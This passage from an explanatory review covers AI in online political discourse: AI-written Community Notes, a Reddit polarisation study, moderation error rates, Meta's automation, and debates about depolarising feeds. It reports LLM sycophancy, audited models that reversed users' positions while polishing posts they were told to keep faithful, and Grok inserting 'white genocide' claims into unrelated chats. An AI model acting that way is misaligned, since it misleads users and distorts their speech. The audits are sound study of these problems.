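The rule also affects the people who write notes and those whose posts receive them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that people whose first note appeared publicly were far more likely to write again, so the system probably loses writers because it displays so few notes. Users whose posts receive a note tend to post less afterwards, according to research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), but *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found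 no detectable loss of followers in the two weeks after a note appeared. None of these studies measured whether reading notes changes how people feel about their political opponents.

### Coordinated raters and machine-written notes

Requiring support from both camps makes it hard for one camp to push a note through by numbers alone, but coordinated groups can still distort the result. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work for X, found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes over the threshold in the core model. X has since deployed countermeasures. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite risk in simulations, where a coordinated minority kept helpful notes hidden. Reducing one risk can worsen the other. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its support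 is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already displayed, which would add 39 per cent more notes and make suppression harder but dishonest promotion easier.

The supply of notes has changed faster than the rule for displaying them. In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes while humans rated them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended. Grok, the chatbot that explains posts to users who ask, is a separate service. By June 2026 X's own AI writer was producing 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had no human-written note.

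R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. On political subjects, the figures were 15.8 and 5.7 per cent. The gap may exist because AI writers work on easier cases, since they choose from posts that users have already flagged.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human notes, but the AI had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Individual raters scored the AI notes higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about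 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

X trained its AI note writer on notes that earlier raters had found helpful. This should make its notes better sourced and more neutral in tone, which raters say they value, but it could also encourage features that appeal to raters and are unrelated to accuracy. Automated filters reject most of its drafts before raters see them. One filter checks the sources of notes on posts with images or video, but another predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, so it could favour the same features.

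### Reddit after ChatGPT

AI notes on X carry a label, but on most forums people can post AI-written text without saying so. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the effect of such text on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people.

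The researchers scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "gas prices" as conservative. They classed people as liberal, neutral or conservative by their average score between June and the start of December 2021. Separate software estimated how toxic each comment was and how close its language was to the word "hate", which they used as a measure of hostility.

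ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Political talk also changes with the seasons, so Wang and colleagues subtracted the change around the same date a year earlier:

effect = (change after 30 November 2022) − (change after 30 November 2021)

Each change is measured from the three months before the date to the three months after. Liberals' comments became more liberal by 0.003 and conservatives' more conservative by about the same amount, while neutral authors' comments barely changed. The scale runs from −1 to +1, but most comments score close to zero, so even this tiny shift would move the median comment on either side into the most extreme 30 per cent. Toxicity fell by 0.002 from an average of 0.173, or about 1 per cent, and hostility fell by a similar proportion.

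Wang and colleagues attribute the increase in polarisation to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with whatever they are given. Replies that looked AI-assisted leaned towards the post they answered. This made people more partisan when they replied to their own side and more moderate when they replied to the other, but the first effect was stronger. Hostility fell in replies to both sides, and also in comments the researchers classed as human-written. They suggest that polite AI text may have changed the forum's norms, so that people writing for themselves became more civil too.

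Some of these findings match the experiments, in which suggestions that helped people express their own position widened the distance between groups, and kinder wording made conversations more pleasant without changing opinions. Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people posted, which may differ from what those people believed.

### What the comparison year can hide

Subtracting the previous year's figures removes seasonal patterns, but not the effects of events that happened only in 2022. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no similar rise in polarisation. The three-week test matters most because it puts the date at the midterm elections.

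The comparison year has a problem that these tests do not remove. The researchers classed people partly by their comments from September to November 2021, which are also that year's "before" months. Suppose Moira happened to use a lot of Democratic phrases that autumn. The researchers would class her as liberal, and when she returned to her usual vocabulary over the winter, she would seem to move towards the centre. The researchers did not use the "before" months of 2022 to class people, so she would show no such move that year. Subtracting her move in the comparison year from her lack of movement in 2022 would make it look as if ChatGPT had pushed her outwards.

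This artefact would be equal and opposite for conservatives and close to zero for neutral authors. It would be largest among people who seldom comment, because averages based on few comments are the least reliable. Wang and colleagues found all of these patterns. Among liberals, for example, the effect on slant was about four times as large for infrequent commenters as for active ones, which they interpret as a sign that infrequent commenters used ChatGPT more. When they moved the launch date back six months, infrequent commenters shifted in the opposite direction. The overlap would also produce that shift if the comparison date moved too, because the classification months would then fall after it. None of this proves that the effect is spurious. Classing people only by their comments from June to August 2021 would remove the overlap, and the researchers already have that data.

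Detecting AI text is another weak point. Wang and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI had built for its 2019 model GPT-2. It gave the average comment a 29 per cent probability of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT's release. They then labelled the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of comments as AI-assisted. They argue that errors average out over millions of comments, but systematic errors would not. The labelled comments were longer, for instance, so they had more room to repeat words from the post they answered. Someone who disputes a post about gun violence will probably use the phrase "gun violence", and the slant measure would count that as moving towards the post's position.

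The classification overlap should not affect the decline in hostility, because the researchers did not classify people by hostility. But autumn 2022, unlike autumn 2021, was the end of an election campaign, so hostility may have fallen that winter for reasons unrelated to AI. The decline among "human" comments is also hard to interpret, because with a detector this unreliable, some of those comments were probably AI-assisted. Their politeness may have come from ChatGPT rather than from people adapting to it.

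## Audits of error and political bias

When the detector in the Reddit study mislabelled a comment, the person who wrote it was not affected. Platforms use similar classifiers to decide which posts to remove, so a mistake can silence someone who broke no rules. Because few posts break the rules, even a fairly accurate classifier will make many of these mistakes.

### Why most removals can be mistakes

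Suppose a site receives a million posts, of which 0.5 per cent break its rules. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Break the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4,750 | 19,900 | 24,650 |
| Left up | 250 | 975,100 | 975,350 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier removes 95 per cent of the posts that break the rules and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It judges about 98 per cent of posts correctly, but about four in five of its removals are mistakes because only one post in 200 breaks the rules. If 5 per cent of posts broke the rules, fewer than three in ten of its removals would be mistakes.

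Real violations are often rarer than in this example. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. At that prevalence, about 97 per cent of the example classifier's removals would be wrong.

Meta's own systems do far better than that. The company publishes the share of its removals that were correct, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the precision of its enforcement. In the first half of 2026 it was about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. To reach 91 per cent in the example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 2,100. A platform can raise its precision by removing only the posts its classifier scores as most likely to break the rules, but it will then miss more violations.

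How large these errors seem depends heavily on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. That can be true even if one in eleven removals is a mistake, because nearly all posts stay up. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports about 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

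Precision measures whether removals followed Meta's own rules, so correctly applying an unfair rule counts as a success. It is also a global average, which can hide low precision in individual languages. If 98 per cent of removals were in languages with 92 per cent precision, and the rest were in a language with 40 per cent precision, the average would still be 91 per cent.

### Errors that fall on some speakers more than others

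Suppose every user in two groups posts one harmless comment a day. The first group writes in a standard language, and the classifier removes 2 per cent of its comments. The second writes in a dialect that the classifier handles badly, and 6 per cent of its comments are removed. After 30 days, 45 per cent of users in the first group and 84 per cent in the second will have lost at least one comment.

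Penalties for repeated violations widen the gap. If the site suspends anyone who has three comments removed within the 30 days, and the errors are independent, it will suspend about 2 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second. The second group's error rate is three times that of the first, but its suspension rate is about twelve times as high. Other users will then see less of what the second group thinks, although its members have broken no rules.

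Poor training data can cause such differences. In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described research by the Center for Democracy and Technology on data sets in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Many of the labels were inconsistent or wrong, partly because companies had hired too few people who spoke the languages. A classifier trained on such labels will repeat their mistakes, and its developers may not notice if they test it on similarly flawed labels.

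Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, cite research finding that platforms moderate conservative, transgender and African-American users more often than others. A higher removal rate does not by itself prove unequal treatment, because the groups could differ in how often they break the rules. An auditor therefore needs to have someone judge the removed posts again to find out how many of the removals were wrong.

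### Arabic posts about Palestine and Israel

Magdy and colleagues examined posts that Facebook had deleted. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Arab users accused Facebook of censoring support for the Palestinians. The researchers asked people to submit their deleted posts and received 448 with enough detail to use. About 82 per cent were about the conflict.

Ten Arab annotators judged each post against short Arabic definitions of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had removed them. The researchers mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers and excluded annotators who got more than a fifth of those wrong. The annotators found no violation in 59.4 per cent of their judgements, and all ten agreed that there was no violation in 28 per cent of the posts.

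The annotators mostly agreed that attacks on Jews, Indians or atheists broke the rules, so they were not simply defending their own side. They disagreed with Facebook most over posts supporting Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups. One deleted post was a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook forbids praise for people involved in terrorism, but the annotators saw the prayer as ordinary respect for the dead. More accurate software would not settle that disagreement, which is about what the rule should cover. Deleting another post, which urged Muslim women to seek education, looks much more like a plain error.

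The study cannot establish Facebook's error rate for Arabic, because people chose which posts to submit and those who felt wronged were probably the most likely to take part. The researchers had no deleted posts from the Israeli side and no annotators from outside the Arab world. They also did not know whether software or a person had made each decision. But the results suggest that the appeals process was failing. About two thirds of the participants had appealed, yet Facebook lifted the account restriction in only 16 of the 448 cases.

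Automated moderation has wrongly removed content about both sides of the Israel-Hamas war. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* describes two videos that Meta's software removed after the attacks of 7 October 2023. One appeared to show Hamas kidnapping a woman, and the other the aftermath of a strike near a hospital in Gaza. Human moderators restored both. Two cases are too few to show that such errors were equally common on each side.

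The best-known figure for Arabic comes from an internal Facebook document of December 2020. EFF reports that Facebook's software for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, an article in *WIRED*, says that the software wrongly flagged posts 77 per cent of the time. This more plausibly means that 77 per cent of the flagged posts were innocent than that Facebook deleted more than three quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts, as EFF's wording literally implies. A Facebook spokesperson told *WIRED* that the figure was wrong and the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

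*WIRED*'s description of the 77 per cent figure as "worse than a coin flip" ignores how rare violations are. If a site flagged posts by tossing a coin and 0.5 per cent of them broke the rules, 99.5 per cent of its flags would be wrong. In the worked example, slightly more than 77 per cent of the classifier's flags are wrong, although it flags only one harmless post in 50. The leaked figure would therefore be compatible with software that did not flag most Arabic posts. Even so, most of the people whose posts were flagged as supporting terrorism would have done nothing wrong.

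### Meta replaces human reviewers

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Facebook staff who reviewed a set of posts by one Arabic-speaking user, El Sokkari, wrongly took action against 90 per cent of them, according to the *WIRED* article. AI moderation should therefore be judged by whether it does better than the people it replaces.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would move much of its moderation to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use LLMs. Meta (2026) argues that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic material, and to areas such as scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing their methods. It says that the systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, and that it previously covered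 about 80 languages.

In early tests, Meta's new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had caught before. However, Meta's examples concern scams, sexual content, impersonation and stolen accounts. None involves deciding whether a political post is hateful or supports terrorism, which depends much more on context and on contested rules. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that each system will have to outperform existing methods before replacing them, and that people will still set the policies and make the final decision on appeals against losing an account.

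By June, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, takes these figures from the *Financial Times*. Some employees warned that Meta was moving too quickly and with too little oversight. In May, it had announced 8,000 job cuts, including staff on teams that deal with abuse. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that people in countries with fragile politics will suffer most from the loss of these staff, because online abuse there has led to violence before.

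Meta told the *Financial Times* that its models make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 per cent more violations. If so, the average decision has improved, but the total number of mistakes would still rise if cheaper reviews led Meta to make over 15 per cent more decisions. The pattern of mistakes may also change, because human reviewers differ in which phrases they misunderstand, while a single model may misread the same dialect word every time it appears.

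### What happens to a post during polishing

Software that rewrites posts or explains them to readers can also distort a debate, even if it removes nothing. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited both uses. Their network model predicts that small shifts in individual messages can add up.

The first audit tested nine LLMs from five model families on human-written texts about 13 contested topics. The models were instructed to improve old tweets and to turn single-sentence arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

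The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). As in the test of whether the Habermas Machine favoured majorities, software turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each topic, they averaged the lists for texts that people had labelled "in favour", and did the same for those labelled "against". A new text gets a higher score the closer it is to the first average compared with the second. The final score combines five such classifiers and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. The bias introduced by an edit is

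β = y − x

where x is the score of the original and y the score of the new version. One tweet from a feminist went from 0.704 to 0.965 after Llama, Meta's open-weight model, had polished it, so β was 0.261.

Gemma 3 12B, the Google model used in the network simulations, shifted the average score significantly on all six topics in the tweets. It moved posts towards supporting abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, towards acknowledging climate change, and away from atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns.

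These averages leave out edits that reversed a post's position, because a user would probably notice and reject them. Such reversals were common on some topics. The table gives the percentage of texts on each side that the classifiers placed on the other side after editing. The results for gun control, nuclear energy and the death penalty come from the single-sentence arguments.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
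|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

If Moira asked Gemma to write up her case against nuclear power, she would have to check the result much more carefully than Tom would. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the audit, reversed fewer posts on most topics, but it turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts that scored as supporting it.

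The shifts on gun control, feminism and the death penalty favour American liberals, while the shift on atheism favours religious conservatives. Earlier research on the opinions LLMs express when asked directly also has mixed results. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models gave left-leaning answers to opinion polls. Buyl and colleagues found that models tend to reflect the prevailing ideology of the region where their developers are based.

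A model's stated opinions also predict its edits imperfectly, with a correlation of only 0.41 across models and topics. On atheism, the models expressed positive views but tended to edit other people's posts to be less favourable to it.

### What the stance scores may be measuring

Some reversals are obvious without a classifier. One tweet mocked worries about melting ice and used a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model rewrote it as an earnest warning about the Arctic. Another model rewrote a tweet tagged "#AbortionIsMurder" and tagged its version "#ProChoice".

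Other scores are more doubtful. Someone joked that people kept asking whether they were going to become a vicar, and the edited version added a request for prayers. The score on atheism fell from 0.23 to 0.06, although neither version argues about the existence of God. When a Clinton supporter asked her campaign to stop sending emails, an edit that hardly changed the message raised the score from 0.72 to 0.98. The score measures the classifiers' confidence about which side a text is on, so a higher number may mean that the author's side has become easier to recognise without the opinion becoming stronger.

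Clearer wording alone should push both sides outwards equally, so a shift in one direction might come from tone instead. Language models tend to make posts more cheerful, and the classifiers may be more likely to label cheerful posts as being in favour of something. This would explain why Gemma's edits moved posts towards both Trump and Clinton. It could also fit the shift against atheism if the cheerful versions of religious posts sound more religious.

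As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views to varying degrees, and the scores for Trump and Clinton moved in opposite directions, as expected. The scores therefore respond to politics, but the check does not show how much of the shift under neutral instructions comes from tone.

The classifiers also make mistakes. They correctly classified about 87 per cent of the human-written tweets and 90 per cent of the arguments, but only 82 per cent of the tweets about feminism. The published figures do not give accuracy separately for each side. If the classifiers misread opponents of feminism more often than supporters, some of the apparent reversals would be classification errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend repeating the work with human readers, who could also say whether they would have accepted the edits. LinkedIn offered a similar tool for more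 than two years before dropping it in 2026.

### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

The second audit concerned X's "Explain this post" button, which prompts Grok to give readers background on a post. X publishes the instructions it gives Grok for this. Tsirtsis and colleagues sent the same instructions to Grok 4.1 Fast through its developer interface, together with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 that were still online. They collected five answers per post, each containing three claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supportive of abortion, opposed to it or neutral.

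Grok supported the position of pro-choice posts in 35 per cent of its claims about them and opposed it in 10 per cent. For pro-life posts, the figures were more than half and 4 per cent. After adjusting for repeated answers about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. The 95 per cent interval runs from 9 to 38 points, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

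They then looked for the cause by removing X's four guidelines one at a time. In the third, X told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. "Based" is internet slang, especially common on the political right, for being unafraid of unpopular opinions. This guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and the difference that remained without it was not statistically significant.

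Scoring was a weak point here too. Tsirtsis and colleagues report no human check of GPT-5.4's classifications. The model received each claim without the post, so it could have counted a sentence that merely explained the author's beliefs as support for them. The guiding examples classified some factual statements, such as when a fetus can feel pain, as support for abortion. A true and relevant fact could therefore count as taking sides. One of the five examples of opposition to abortion also appeared twice.

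The experiment with the guidelines is more convincing than the overall percentages, because the posts and the judge stayed the same while the instructions changed. If the judge consistently misread certain kinds of claim, it would have done so under every set of instructions. But the experiment used 78 old posts on one issue, and Grok might lean differently on other issues. Neither this audit nor the one on editing tested a model that decides what to remove, so the results do not show how Meta's moderation models treat the left and the right.

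### Accident, inheritance and intent

A tool can favour one side because it malfunctioned, because its model learned a bias in training, or because its owner or a government set it up that way, and the result may look the same to users.

The clearest accident in Meta's recent reports is a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025. There is no evidence that it was deliberate or favoured a political side.

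The editing audit provides the best example of inherited bias. Models from competing companies shifted opinions in largely similar directions, despite instructions to preserve the original meaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models learned from much the same internet text. They did not test this explanation, and the companies' similar methods for making models polite and helpful could also be the cause.

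The simplest deliberate restrictions are those that governments require. Meta restricted over 27 million items in the second half of 2025 because of local laws, including content it automatically blocked in Indonesia. The total does not show how much was political speech. Platform owners also set political rules openly. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement, or Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, if it also contained signs of a threat.

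X's guideline for Grok is harder to classify. The company chose the words, and the experiment indicates that they caused most of the pro-life lean, but the guideline does not mention abortion. X may have wanted that result, or it may have wanted a more provocative chatbot and never checked how this would affect its answers on particular issues. An audit can identify the instruction that caused a bias without showing why the company wrote it.

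Two disputes in October 2026 show how hard it is to identify the cause from outside. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action to encourage early voting. According to Wallace, a Meta executive first blamed unusually high activity on the account, then said the next day that security systems had detected an automated tool reading profiles and posts. Both explanations describe an accident, but the change from one to the other made both harder to trust.

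In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It cited, among other examples, comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner, which Meta's software had translated as "future president". It also said Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay a fine of about $98,000 a day.

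Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. The difference is a reason for suspicion but not proof of bias, because a single bug can easily affect one campaign more than another. To tell a bug from bias, investigators would need to know which system acted on each post and what instructions it had. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's lean to one sentence in its instructions only because X had published them. The prosecutors told the court that Meta had still not explained how its AI treated content about each candidate.

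## Arguments for and against steering public opinion

Many of the biases that auditors have found may be accidents. Depolarising feeds and chatbots raise a different question, because their makers intend to change what people feel or think. The case for using them runs roughly as follows:

1. Hostility between political camps harms democracy.
2. Social media feeds already affect that hostility.
3. No way of ranking posts is neutral, so a platform cannot avoid having some influence.
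4. A platform may therefore choose a ranking that divides people less, and perhaps ought to.

The three premises do not fully support the conclusion, because they do not establish who is entitled to make the choice or what users could lose from it.

### Whether hostility erodes democratic norms

Stray and colleagues write that affective polarisation makes people less tolerant, weakens support for democratic norms, makes compromise difficult and can lead to violence. They acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find limited evidence for the effects on norms and violence. The usual argument is that people who loathe the other party cannot bear to see it win, so they excuse cheating that would stop it. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021) argued in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* that polarisation weakens support for norms such as checks and balances.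 But a survey that finds hostile partisans more willing to bend the rules cannot show that hostility is the reason.

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested this by changing people's feelings. In four of their five surveys, Americans played a game in which another player could send them money, which was tripled before it arrived, and they decided how much to return. The researchers led participants to believe that the other player belonged to the opposing party and had decided whether to trust them largely because of their politics. Over three rounds, some participants met only players who sent money, and others met only players who sent nothing.

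People who met trusting opponents felt much warmer towards the other party's supporters and more comfortable about mixing with them. Their support for democratic norms did not change, and neither did their estimates of unemployment and Covid deaths under Donald Trump or their reaction to learning how their own member of Congress had voted. Broockman and colleagues argue that dislike affects people's answers to vague hypothetical questions, while concrete political choices depend more on things like the economy and a candidate's policies.

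This is good evidence that warmth can increase briefly, but weaker evidence about hostility that has built up over decades. The researchers measured only immediate outcomes, and they mostly succeeded in reducing hostility, not increasing it. If someone has come to excuse a rigged election after years of contempt, three rounds with a generous stranger may not change that.

Another possibility is that the United States is unusual. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a survey experiment that the political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues ran in nine democracies. They told a third of participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. Across all nine countries, this made people less willing to discriminate against supporters of the party they liked least, and more supportive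 of that party's right to stand in elections.

Berntzen concludes that too much polarisation is dangerous, but the results do not consistently support this. Support for aggression and tolerance of rule-breaking by politicians did not change. In Italy, people warmed to their opponents but became less democratic on several measures. Listing similarities might also make someone readier to grant both parties the same rights for reasons other than the change in feeling. In the United States the exercise had little effect, and Berntzen suggests that hostility there may be too high for an experiment to reduce. But Broockman and colleagues did reduce it, without changing support for democratic norms.

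Finkel, Landry and colleagues (2024) criticise the feeling thermometer in *Partisan Antipathy and the Erosion of Democratic Norms*. They argue that coldness toward opponents matters less than political sectarianism, which they define as a combination of finding opponents incomprehensible, disliking them and thinking them evil. They measured sectarianism with nine questions in a survey of 1,331 Americans. People who scored higher were more willing to support illegal redistricting and political violence, and thermometer ratings did not help predict this willingness once the researchers accounted for sectarianism. In another survey, sectarianism predicted the attitudes people expressed about seven months later, just before the 2022 midterm elections.

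This is plausible, since someone can feel cold towards a party without wanting its supporters to lose their rights. But the scale is close in meaning to what it predicts. Anyone who calls their opponents evil will probably also agree that their party should do whatever it must to pass its policies. Finkel and colleagues also ran two experiments with a video in which partisans learn that the other side is less extreme than they expected. The video could change both sets of attitudes independently, so the experiments cannot fully settle whether one causes the other.

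If Finkel and colleagues are right, researchers have been judging depolarising feeds by the wrong measure. A feed could make people feel two points warmer towards their political opponents without changing the dangerous attitudes, and Stray and colleagues found no change in support for partisan violence. There is better evidence for the more modest premise that hostility makes people avoid their opponents and treat them unfairly. That is a reason to reduce hostility, but a threat to elections would be a much stronger reason to override what users want to read.

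### From "no neutral option" to "this option"

There is reasonable evidence that feeds affect hostility, but the effects are small. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of a little over two points in their experiments, and the Meta teams could not detect any.

The claim that no ranking is neutral is easier to defend. A site has to show comments in some order. Even sorting them by date favours whoever posts most often, and a random order favours whichever camp has written more comments.

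Every rule affects opinion, but that does not entitle a platform to choose a rule for the sake of those effects. Similarly, any election day will suit some voters better than others, but a council's governing party may not choose the day that keeps the most opponents at home.

A choice of rule is legitimate only if people in both camps could accept the reason for it, such as reducing threats rather than increasing support for the power station. The operator should also be willing to say publicly what the rule is for, and people should be able to refuse it without undue hardship. A gardening forum can easily meet these conditions, but the last is harder to meet on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, because people who leave may lose touch with everyone they know there.

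Supporters of bridging can reply that the engagement feed fails the same test. Its operator also chose it for a purpose, and keeping people on the platform longer matters more to the company than to its users. This is a strong argument against treating the engagement feed as the natural default. But it does not show that a depolarising feed should replace it, because a platform could also offer several rankings or ask people what they want to see.

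The argument therefore supports the claim that re-ranking feeds is permissible much better than the claim that it is a duty. Establishing a duty would require evidence that feeds do serious harm and that the new ranking would undo much of it. In the largest trial so far, re-ranking reduced the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

### Healthy conflict and false calm

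The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict between groups is permanent, that every consensus excludes somebody, and that democracy should give conflict an outlet instead of trying to replace it with agreement. *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) distinguishes enemies, whom people want to destroy, from adversaries, whose ideas people fight but whose right to defend those ideas they accept. Mouffe calls politics between adversaries "agonistic". She also warns that when the main parties converge, voters who see no real choice may turn to movements that do treat opponents as enemies. If so, a tool that reduces issue polarisation could increase affective polarisation.

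Stray and colleagues have a good reply to the objection from agonistic theory. They describe disagreement and conflict as basic to democracy and not necessarily harmful. They think the problem begins when disagreement hardens into strong loyalty to one side and hostility to the other. They therefore aim for constructive conflict rather than consensus, which is close to Mouffe's hope of turning enemies into adversaries. The agonistic objection is serious for Walter's chatbot, which shifted people's positions on Ukraine, but weaker for a feed that ranks threats and insults lower.

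Whether a feed achieves constructive conflict depends on which posts it leaves out. Under Diverse Approval, one of the five algorithms in the trial, people could still read about politics, but a campaign that appealed to only one party would have had difficulty reaching them. Researchers could check for this by counting the posts with political demands that remain after re-ranking and recording whose demands they are.

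This matters most to people who want change. Writing from Birmingham jail in 1963, Martin Luther King criticised moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to justice. Civil rights protesters created tension deliberately, and a feed that promoted only what both they and segregationists liked would have shown very little of their campaign. Walter's Ukraine trial shows the bias towards existing policy more plainly, because the middle option the chatbot recommended was already government policy.

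A related worry is that people who feel less hostile will stop taking part in politics. There is little evidence of this so far. In the nine-country experiment, people who had listed similarities with their opponents were no less likely to say they intended to vote. But the experiment did not measure whether they would still organise a protest, which takes much more effort than voting.

### Anger and the rules of civility

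Rules about tone can also favour people who have little to be angry about. Suppose a woman who lives near the proposed power station writes that the company is gambling with her children's lives and that its supporters should be ashamed. A company spokesman posts a courteous but misleading reply about safety. Software that scores tone would promote his comment and demote hers. One of the feeds that Stray and colleagues tested demoted moral outrage and alienation, and people with a serious grievance are likely to express both.

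The best reply is that moderators can act against abuse while still allowing anger. Heitmayer (2026) analysed interviews with 32 Reddit moderators, who together oversaw 123 communities. The moderators valued civility and rational argument much as theorists of deliberation do, but gave less weight to equality because they wanted to exclude people acting in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to put things right after breaking a rule. Moderators issue warnings and temporary bans, so one furious comment need not lead to permanent exclusion.

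This gives the angry neighbour a chance to rephrase her comment, whereas a feed that silently demotes it does not. But the interviews were with moderators, who may see bad faith in what the commenter considers a matter of principle. For example, someone who refuses to apologise for calling a policy murderous may sincerely believe that it is.

### The middle is only a position

The midpoint between two camps is not especially likely to be true. On a scale from 0 to 10, camps at 4 and 6 have a midpoint of 5. If the second camp moves to 10, the midpoint becomes 7, although nothing else has changed. A tool that draws people to the middle therefore rewards a camp for becoming more extreme. It also gives absurd answers to questions of fact. If one side says that a reactor design has failed twice and the other says it has never failed, the midpoint is one failure, which neither side claims.

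Defenders can reply that they offer the midpoint as a compromise, not as the truth. This is reasonable when people must share something, such as a budget, and live with the result. On factual questions, a tool should follow the evidence even when that pleases only one side. Bridging rules have trouble doing this, as Community Notes' record on election claims shows.

Deliberative theorists also object to agreement as a goal. They hold that a decision gets its legitimacy from the reasoning that led to it, so agreement reached without reasoning has little value. Zaghouani draws on critics of AI mediation to argue that people must be able to trace and challenge how a system has represented them, and proposes that every machine-written summary include a line naming the remaining conflicts of value. The summary of a compromise over the power station could then record that the town still disagrees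 about whether any risk of an accident is acceptable. This would take little effort and would make it harder to present a compromise as a change in people's views.

### Who holds the lever

These objections would matter less if control over the tools were widely shared. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the fear that one company could change what millions of people believe, then tests the effect of a subtler attempt.

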